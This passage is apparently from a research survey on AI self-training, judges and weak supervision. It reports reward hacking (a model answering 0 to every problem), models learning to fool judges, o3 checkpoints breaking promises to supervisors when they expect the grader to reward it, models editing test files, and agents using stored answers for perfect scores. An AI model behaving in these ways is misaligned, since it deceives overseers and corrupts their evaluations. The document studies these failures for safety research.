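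The model also has to produce the best answer occasionally. If that answer has a probability of 1 in 200, a developer needs about 600 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows with the average of 1/p over the questions, where p is the probability of the most likely answer. This limit applies to any method that only samples the original model's answers and looks up their probabilities. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes avoid it.

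### A mathematical model of the slowdown

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, use two equations to describe how self-improvement slows down. Their "solver" is the model in the role of generator. Let S be the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers, and V its uncertainty about the answers it picks as the best of several samples. Lower values are better. Sun and colleagues assume that the difference between them drives the improvement in both:

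dS/dt = −αE and dV/dt = −βE, where E = k(S − V) − b.

Here t is training time, k and b are constants fitted to the data, and α is greater than β because the solver improves faster than the verifier. As S catches up with V, the driving force E weakens, so both curves flatten exponentially towards a limit. If k(α − β) is 0.7 and b is zero, the gap roughly halves in each pass through the data. The solver's final uncertainty is

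(αV₀ − βS₀ + αb/k) / (α − β),

where S₀ and V₀ are the starting values. Suppose S₀ is 1.0, V₀ is 0.6, b is zero and the solver improves twice as fast as the verifier. Both then end at 0.2. If the verifier did not improve at all, the solver would stop at 0.6, so much of the predicted gain comes from judgement improving during training.

Sun and colleagues found that the exponential shape fitted several models well, although the equations only describe the shape of training curves and do not derive it from how neural networks learn. S and V also measure uncertainty, so both could fall while a model became more confident in wrong answers.

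Outside data can lower the limit. If a different verifier judges some of the answers, V falls and the solver has more room to improve. Both the equations and the experiments suggest that, when such data are limited, it makes little difference whether a developer uses them early or late.

### A capability threshold in logic puzzles

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares self-training with training on correct labels, using Knights and Knaves puzzles. In each puzzle, every person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model has to work out who is which from their statements. Puzzles with more people are harder.

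The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution several times. It was then trained with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions, excluding solutions on which its judgements were too divided. In a second version, the model revised its rejected solutions, and the researchers kept pairs in which it rejected one attempt and accepted the next. The training puzzles involved two or three people, and the test puzzles involved two to eight.

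| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revisions | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smallest model barely improved, and the middle one improved considerably. When the largest also used revisions, it came within a point of the result with correct labels. Qi and colleagues conclude that self-training requires a minimum level of capability. Small models made too many errors when checking solutions and often changed ones that were already right.

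The results for models using only their own verdicts are slightly too favourable because they come from the best of four settings for how consistent the verdicts had to be. The other three settings made the smallest model worse, and a developer without correct answers would have had trouble telling which setting to use.

Self-training also had a limited effect on the hardest puzzles, which involved six to eight people. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 10.3% of these before training, and further rounds, including some on puzzles with four or five people, raised this to about 20%. When the model trained on its own verdicts for the easier puzzles and on correct labels for those with four or five people, it reached 29.8%. Self-training improved the model's chance of solving a puzzle on the first attempt, but hardly changed its chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. The model became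 more likely to give solutions it could already find, as sharpening predicts.

The order of supervision seemed to matter in these experiments. Using the model's own verdicts first and correct labels second gave an overall accuracy of 53.3%, compared with 48.0% for the reverse order. This does not necessarily contradict Sun and colleagues, because the second stage used harder puzzles. The benefit may have come from having correct labels for the harder puzzles, rather than from having them later.

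Gains were much smaller on ordinary mathematics. After training on 20,000 reasoning prompts, many without checkable answers, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and did not improve on school mathematics.

### Recognising facts before recalling them

A model can also have a gap on factual questions, depending on how often it has seen the fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as that the substance Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained the models only on paraphrases of each fact and tested recall and recognition throughout.

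All the models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. With enough training, recall usually caught up. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, recall deteriorated much more than recognition.

Deployed models show a similar pattern. GPT-5.4 with little reasoning was right 50% of the time when asked for basketball scores from around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted correct ones 80% of the time and rejected altered ones 88% of the time. If it could reject its own wrong answers equally well, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise its accuracy to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.06), or 87%. But its own wrong guesses are presumably harder for it to reject than scores altered by someone else. This may partly explain why Song and colleagues, who tested models on their own answers, found almost no gap on trivia.

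Changing facts cause another difficulty. Davidson and colleagues trained models to replace an old answer with a new one. The models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as correct. Davidson and colleagues did not test self-training, but a model like this, used as a verifier, would not filter out outdated answers.

### Majority vote as a reward

A model can also supply its own labels without judging any answers. In a common method, the model answers each question several times, the most frequent answer becomes the label, and reinforcement learning rewards every response that matches the label.

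Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. If it answers the question five times independently, the majority answer is right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority answer is right 32% of the time. Training the model to give the majority answer therefore makes it better at questions it usually gets right and worse at questions it usually gets wrong.

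If the model's most common answer starts out right on 70% of the questions and wrong on the other 30%, average accuracy rises from 54% to about 57% after one round and approaches that 70% with more rounds. If there are equal numbers of each kind of question, the gains and losses cancel out and accuracy stays at 50%, while the model becomes more certain of all its answers.

Some real models have exceeded the limit that this reasoning implies. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite an early success with a training method called TTRL, which raised the MATH-500 accuracy of a vote among 64 Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, even single answers were more accurate on average than the original vote.

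### When the model learns only to agree

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several Qwen and Llama models using a vote among 16 answers. Only models that had received extra mathematical pretraining improved reliably. Rewarding the models' confidence directly eventually caused performance to collapse in every setting.

Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, improved on science questions at first, but its performance collapsed after about 500 training steps. By step 846, it was giving 0 as its final answer regardless of the problem. In one case, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but still gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because all its answers agreed. This is a clear case of reward hacking, which the training reward alone would not have revealed.

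Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warned that a model could satisfy a majority-vote reward by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. Their alternative, CoVo, also scores the reasoning. At each step of a solution, it measures which of the sampled final answers the model finds most likely. A solution gets a higher reward if its own final answer is the most likely one at most steps and if the model settles on that answer early. Training with CoVo raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on MATH-500 to 51.2%, close to the 51.8% it reached with correct labels.

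CoVo could detect a solution whose working leads to 68.4 but whose final answer is 0, as long as another sample's final answer is 68.4. If every sample's final answer is 0, CoVo has no other answer to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for less predictable reasoning, which is meant to keep the model from giving the same answer in every sample.

### How wrong votes can still help

Wilson and colleagues explain the successes by how training combines questions. Each training step adds up the changes computed from all the questions in a batch and applies the total to the same parameters. In their measurements, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that question. Wrong labels therefore do little harm unless many of them push the model in the same direction.

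Suppose a batch contains 400 questions, and the correct label for each would push the model one unit in the same useful direction. A quarter of the labels are wrong, and each of these adds an error of three units. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they add up to about 3 × √100, or 30 units, compared with a useful push of 400. If they all point the same way, they add up to 300 units. A larger batch shrinks unrelated errors relative to the useful push, but does not shrink errors that point the same way.

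To test this, Wilson and colleagues calculated the updates that different rewards would produce from the same responses. They measured how well each update aligned with the one from correct labels, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were as follows:

| Reward | Rewards that were wrong | Alignment |
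|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, some flipped according to response length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, more flipped according to response length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Random errors left the direction intact, while the same number of errors based on length nearly destroyed it. The errors in the majority vote behaved like random ones. Of 76 questions where Qwen3-4B's majority answer was wrong, the update from the whole batch would still have made the right answer more likely on 82%.

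The collapse to 0 fits this account, because rewarding 0 on every question pushes the model in the same direction each time. Repetition may also have contributed. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when a model revisits the same questions. With 1,024 training questions and 64 in each step, Qwen2.5-3B would have seen each question about 50 times by step 846.

However, a good direction at the start does not guarantee a good result. In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.2 3B had an alignment of almost exactly 1 before training. When Rahman and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics with majority votes, its reward rose but its test performance got worse. The two studies used different training questions, but the contrast suggests that errors can become shared, or build up, during training.

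Even in the successful runs, correct labels worked better. After 20 training steps, the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers from Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with correct labels. The accuracy of single answers rose by 24 points with majority-vote rewards and 26 with correct labels. Majority-vote training thus mostly taught the model to give on its first attempt the answer that a vote would already have produced. The model also learned some new answers, since 13 of the 66 hardest-level problems that the original majority got wrong had a correct majority after training. That is about three times as many as would change by chance in a new set of samples.

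### Preparing a model for its own rewards

Rahman and colleagues tested whether a model that had failed to learn from majority votes could do so after preparation. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 43,500 mathematics problems with full written reasoning, majority-vote training improved it modestly. The gains were much larger when they further pretrained the model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not work, even after the extra pretraining.

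The researchers attribute the difference to whether a model's reasoning supports its answers. Before this preparation, Llama often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support them, and its training reward rose quickly while its performance on new problems improved little. But the preparation was a form of outside supervision, because the researchers had kept only reasoning that led to a correct final answer.

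## How critics and judges mislead the models they train

Majority-vote training can still work when many labels are wrong, as long as the errors push the model in unrelated directions. But if a judge keeps making the same kind of mistake, the model can learn the pattern. The judge may accept wrong answers that look convincing, or overlook errors that it would make itself. Training can also teach a model to seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or leave it confidently wrong on questions where its supervisor is unsure.

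### Convincing answers that are wrong

A judge without an answer key can only assess whether an answer looks right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied what a model learns from such a judge. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K, judged its own answers, and was trained with DPO on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. Zhou checked the final answers against the correct ones but did not use the results in training.

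This self-play raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The model's mistakes had become harder to spot, but not through padding, since the wrong answers that the judge accepted were neatly set out and shorter on average than before. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy did not widen. The judge's reward had therefore caused the inflated pass rate.

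Other judges, which had played no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the mildest of three runs. Averaged over all three, the unanimous panel accepted 44% of the errors before self-play and 65% after, so much of the weakness was there from the start and training made it worse. Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward did not help. The panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, also accepted more.

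The distance between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy is

(1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected.

Suppose the generator's accuracy is 20%, and the judge accepts 90% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy is then 0.72 − 0.01, or 71 percentage points. The largest possible gap is 1 − accuracy, which is 80 points here and occurs when the judge accepts every answer. The danger is therefore greatest where the generator is often wrong.

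Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the generator's reasoning and making it reply in a fixed format. With reasoning on, the same model got 84% of a related set of problems right, so the gap could be at most 16 points. After self-play it was about 9. The judge still accepted 54% of the remaining errors, so a small gap does not mean the judge is good at catching mistakes.

The effect does not depend on suppressing reasoning, though. In a programming test that involved no training, Qwen3-1.7B reasoned normally, wrote 16 programs for each problem and picked one that it judged correct. Choosing among 16 programs instead of taking one widened the gap from 20 points to 59, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. With Gemma 3 12B as both generator and judge on GSM8K, self-play inflated the judge's pass rate in three of five runs.

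The best remedy Zhou found was to make the judge solve the problem before judging. When the judge was only told to recompute the answer and to reject if unsure, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing the two cut this to 1.2%, even though it could see the generator's answer. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its rate of false acceptance can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7% on these problems.

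In further runs, the judge solved each problem without seeing the generator's answer, and its verdict served as the training reward. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented false progress, but accuracy hardly changed.

It also relied on a judge that could solve 93% of the problems, while the restricted generator solved about 20%. A weak supervisor lacks this advantage because it is less capable than the model it supervises. In the programming test, having the judge solve each problem first reduced the gap from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but widened it from 59 to 64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong.

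### Scores that rise during refinement

A generator can exploit a judge without any change to its weights, by revising its work in response to the judge's comments. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 edited 23 college application essays over five rounds. One copy of the model scored and commented on each draft, and another rewrote it. People with a humanities background scored the drafts using the same rubric, and nobody scored two drafts from the same series of edits.

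The model's scores rose well above the human ones, and the average human score fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation kept improving by both measures, but human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one round or fell later. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and human ratings of its later drafts rose.

The inflation seems to have come mainly from shared history. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time and none of the earlier discussion, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation was also no longer statistically significant when the author and judge could see different numbers of earlier rounds. Scoring each draft in a fresh conversation is therefore an easy precaution, but it would not have prevented Zhou's errors from fooling judges, since those judges had never seen the problems discussed. The evidence comes from only two older models and one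 rather subjective task.

A system that keeps revising a reusable prompt can spread this kind of error much further than one essay. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revised prompt that raised a judge's approval of a system's explanations from 23% to 80%. The prompt had taught the system the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

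### Critics that share the generator's errors

Model judges often favour their own answers. In a medical test described in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, yet Qwen ranked them higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges must have been responding mostly to the answers themselves.

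A judge's preference for its own output can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) compared judges that can read images and found signs of favouritism in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models. However, *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found self-preference in five of six judges, while two judges marked down other models of their own general type.

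*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* looked for a broader pattern, in which judges favour any model that makes similar mistakes. Accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for this. The basic formula is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually do so on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The paper's version also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

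*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested nine models as judges of exam answers from 39 models, without giving them an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84 across the judges, and remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the accuracy of the models being judged.

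Similarity also matters for weak labels. Across 12 supervisor-student pairs and 15 tasks, students gained more when their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models. The supervisor may have taught the student new knowledge as well as eliciting what it already knew. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42% of the time, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses because the questions were yes/no.

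A critic from another model family therefore seems sensible, and some evidence supports it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that verification by a model from a different family often helped more than self-verification. As models became stronger, they got worse at checking their own solutions and better at checking solutions from other families.

The benefit of combining judges depends on how much their errors differ. In Zhou's programming test, Qwen3-1.7B accepted 45% of the wrong programs, Gemma 60% and Qwen3-8B 26%. If their errors were independent, all three would accept about 7% of the wrong programs. All three accepted 16%, which is lower than any single model's rate but more than twice the rate expected from independent errors.

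A judge from another model family gives much less protection once the generator trains against it. A Qwen generator trained against a Llama judge still ended with a 40-point gap between the share of its answers that the judge passed and the share that were correct. A model from another family helps most when it is good at the task, makes different mistakes from the generator and supplies no reward that the generator can learn to exploit.

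Model families may also be becoming more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that, among 130 models available by early 2025, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The evidence is correlational and the models are now old, but the trend is worrying for anyone who plans to rely on a panel of the strongest available judges.

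### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model may go beyond exploiting particular mistakes and learn to work out what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It is difficult to detect in ordinary training because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what the developers want.

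The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the two disagree by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In these, an automated grader rewards one style of code, such as double quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, which did not mention these preferences. For a given style,

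grader gap = how often the model uses it when the grader wants it − how often it uses it when the leadership wants it.

A model that uses double quotation marks 70% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second has a 40-point gap in the grader's favour. A model that follows its developers has a negative gap. Changing both beliefs at once matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes might reasonably assume that users like it too.

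Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model favoured the grader by a wider margin as training went on. Its preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies the method to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could not finish its task without it. The figures show how often it broke the promise:

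| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A late checkpoint could therefore look honest in a test only because it predicted that the test rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. For one coding style, this training raised gpt-oss-120b's average grader gap from 33 points to 86, and Kimi K2.5's from 2 to 15. The measure evidently picks up something related to reward hacking. But the o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and fine-tuning on false documents may have changed the model in other ways. The result is also weak evidence about the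 released o3, which had further training.

A better critic would not necessarily solve this problem. It would stop rewarding wrong answers, but a model could still learn to seek an accurate grader's approval and then behave badly when no grader was present. More varied training tasks may not help either, since a model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward will score well on all of them. Højmark and colleagues did not test a remedy, but they recommend measuring reward-seeking at checkpoints throughout training, which would at least give developers a warning before release.

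### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

A strong model can also err on questions where its weak supervisor is too uncertain to correct it. Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term *weak-to-strong deception* for such failures. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure them that needs only the two models' confidence and a set of human preferences.

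For a pair of responses, let a be the average log-probability per token that a model gives to the response people preferred, and b the average for the other. The model's confidence in the right choice is

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a score below 0.5 means the model favours the wrong response. Osooli and colleagues measure the share of the student's errors in which the student scores below 0.25 while the supervisor scores between 0.25 and 0.75. An error with the student at 0.1 and the supervisor at 0.55 counts, but one with both at 0.1 does not, because the student may have copied its supervisor's mistake.

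The study tested four pipelines with Llama models and two sets of preferences, mainly about harmless behaviour. The supervisor learned from human preferences through either fine-tuning on the preferred responses or RLHF. It then relabelled new pairs of responses, and the student learned from those labels through either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with a reward model.

| Supervisor's training → student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
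|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning → fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning → reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| RLHF → fine-tuning | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| RLHF → reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

In all four comparisons, students trained by reinforcement learning made more of these confident errors than fine-tuned students. The supervisor's training also mattered. For students trained by reinforcement learning, an RLHF-trained supervisor led to far more of these errors on PKU-SafeRLHF but fewer on HH-RLHF. For fine-tuned students, it led to slightly more on both datasets.

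Osooli and colleagues suggest using the spread of the student's confidence scores as an early warning, since it had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the measure across the eight results. Some of that correlation probably follows from how the measure is defined. In the fine-tuning pipelines on PKU-SafeRLHF, the scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.12. If they centred on 0.5, few could fall below 0.25, however often the student was wrong. In the pipeline that reached 45.7%, the standard deviation was about 0.30.

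The word "deception" is also misleading here, because the measure counts confident errors where the supervisor is unsure. It does not test whether the student knows the right answer, can tell where its supervisor is weak, or intends anything by the error. Højmark and colleagues come closer to testing a motive, because they change what a model believes and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

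Yang and colleagues proposed reducing the problem by bootstrapping through models of intermediate size. Osooli and colleagues tested no remedy. A developer with a few trustworthy labels could reasonably use them on the questions where the supervisor is least sure, since the supervisor's labels carry little information there.

### What the remedies cost

Persuasive but wrong answers are least likely to pass executable checks. Zhou's judges accepted tidy programs that failed when run. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a model's approval can never override a failed mechanical check. These checks take work to write and run, and they cover only what a program can test.

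Judging systems can also have faults. In an early version of Wahi's system, a model rewriting another's instructions for rating code replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, so the scoring program filled in a default rating of 3 out of 5. On average, this was closer to the reference scores than the earlier ratings were, so the system kept the placeholder as an improvement. The models that Redwood trained went further and learned to edit the test files.

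Held-out correct answers reveal when a judge's scores have stopped tracking quality, as they did in Zhou's experiments. Producing those answers may be expensive even for ordinary work. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 code directories in Wahi's benchmark, and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39.

The held-out answers also have to be correct and stay hidden. In one case, a corrupted label led Wahi's system to delete correct compliance rules. In another, agents found stored answers and got a perfect score, though their real pass rate was 68%. Wahi now plants test cases that no agent can pass honestly, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. Repeatedly choosing methods by their scores on the same answers also makes those scores weaker evidence, as with the agents that searched for a higher PGR. For work beyond human ability, there may be no answers to hold out.

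Solving a problem before judging an answer to it requires no answer key, but it takes more computation. In Zhou's experiments with Gemma, the judge that solved the problem first could write up to 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge up to 256, so some of the first judge's advantage may have come from the extra reasoning. The method also needs answers that are easy to compare, which rules out most essays and research reports, and it misses any mistake that the judge and generator both make. Its greatest limitation for weak supervision is that the judge has to be able to do the task.

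Varied critics suit a wider range of work, including writing. They need several model calls per answer, and a developer has to find models that are both competent and different enough to be worth combining. They are useful for checking finished answers but much less dependable as a training reward, since Zhou's generator learned to produce answers that three judges all accepted. If resources allow, it makes sense to keep at least one critic out of training and compare its verdicts with those of the judges that supply the reward. Agreement would still be weak evidence that the answers are right, because the held-out judge in Zhou's experiment accepted 85% of the wrong answers by the end.
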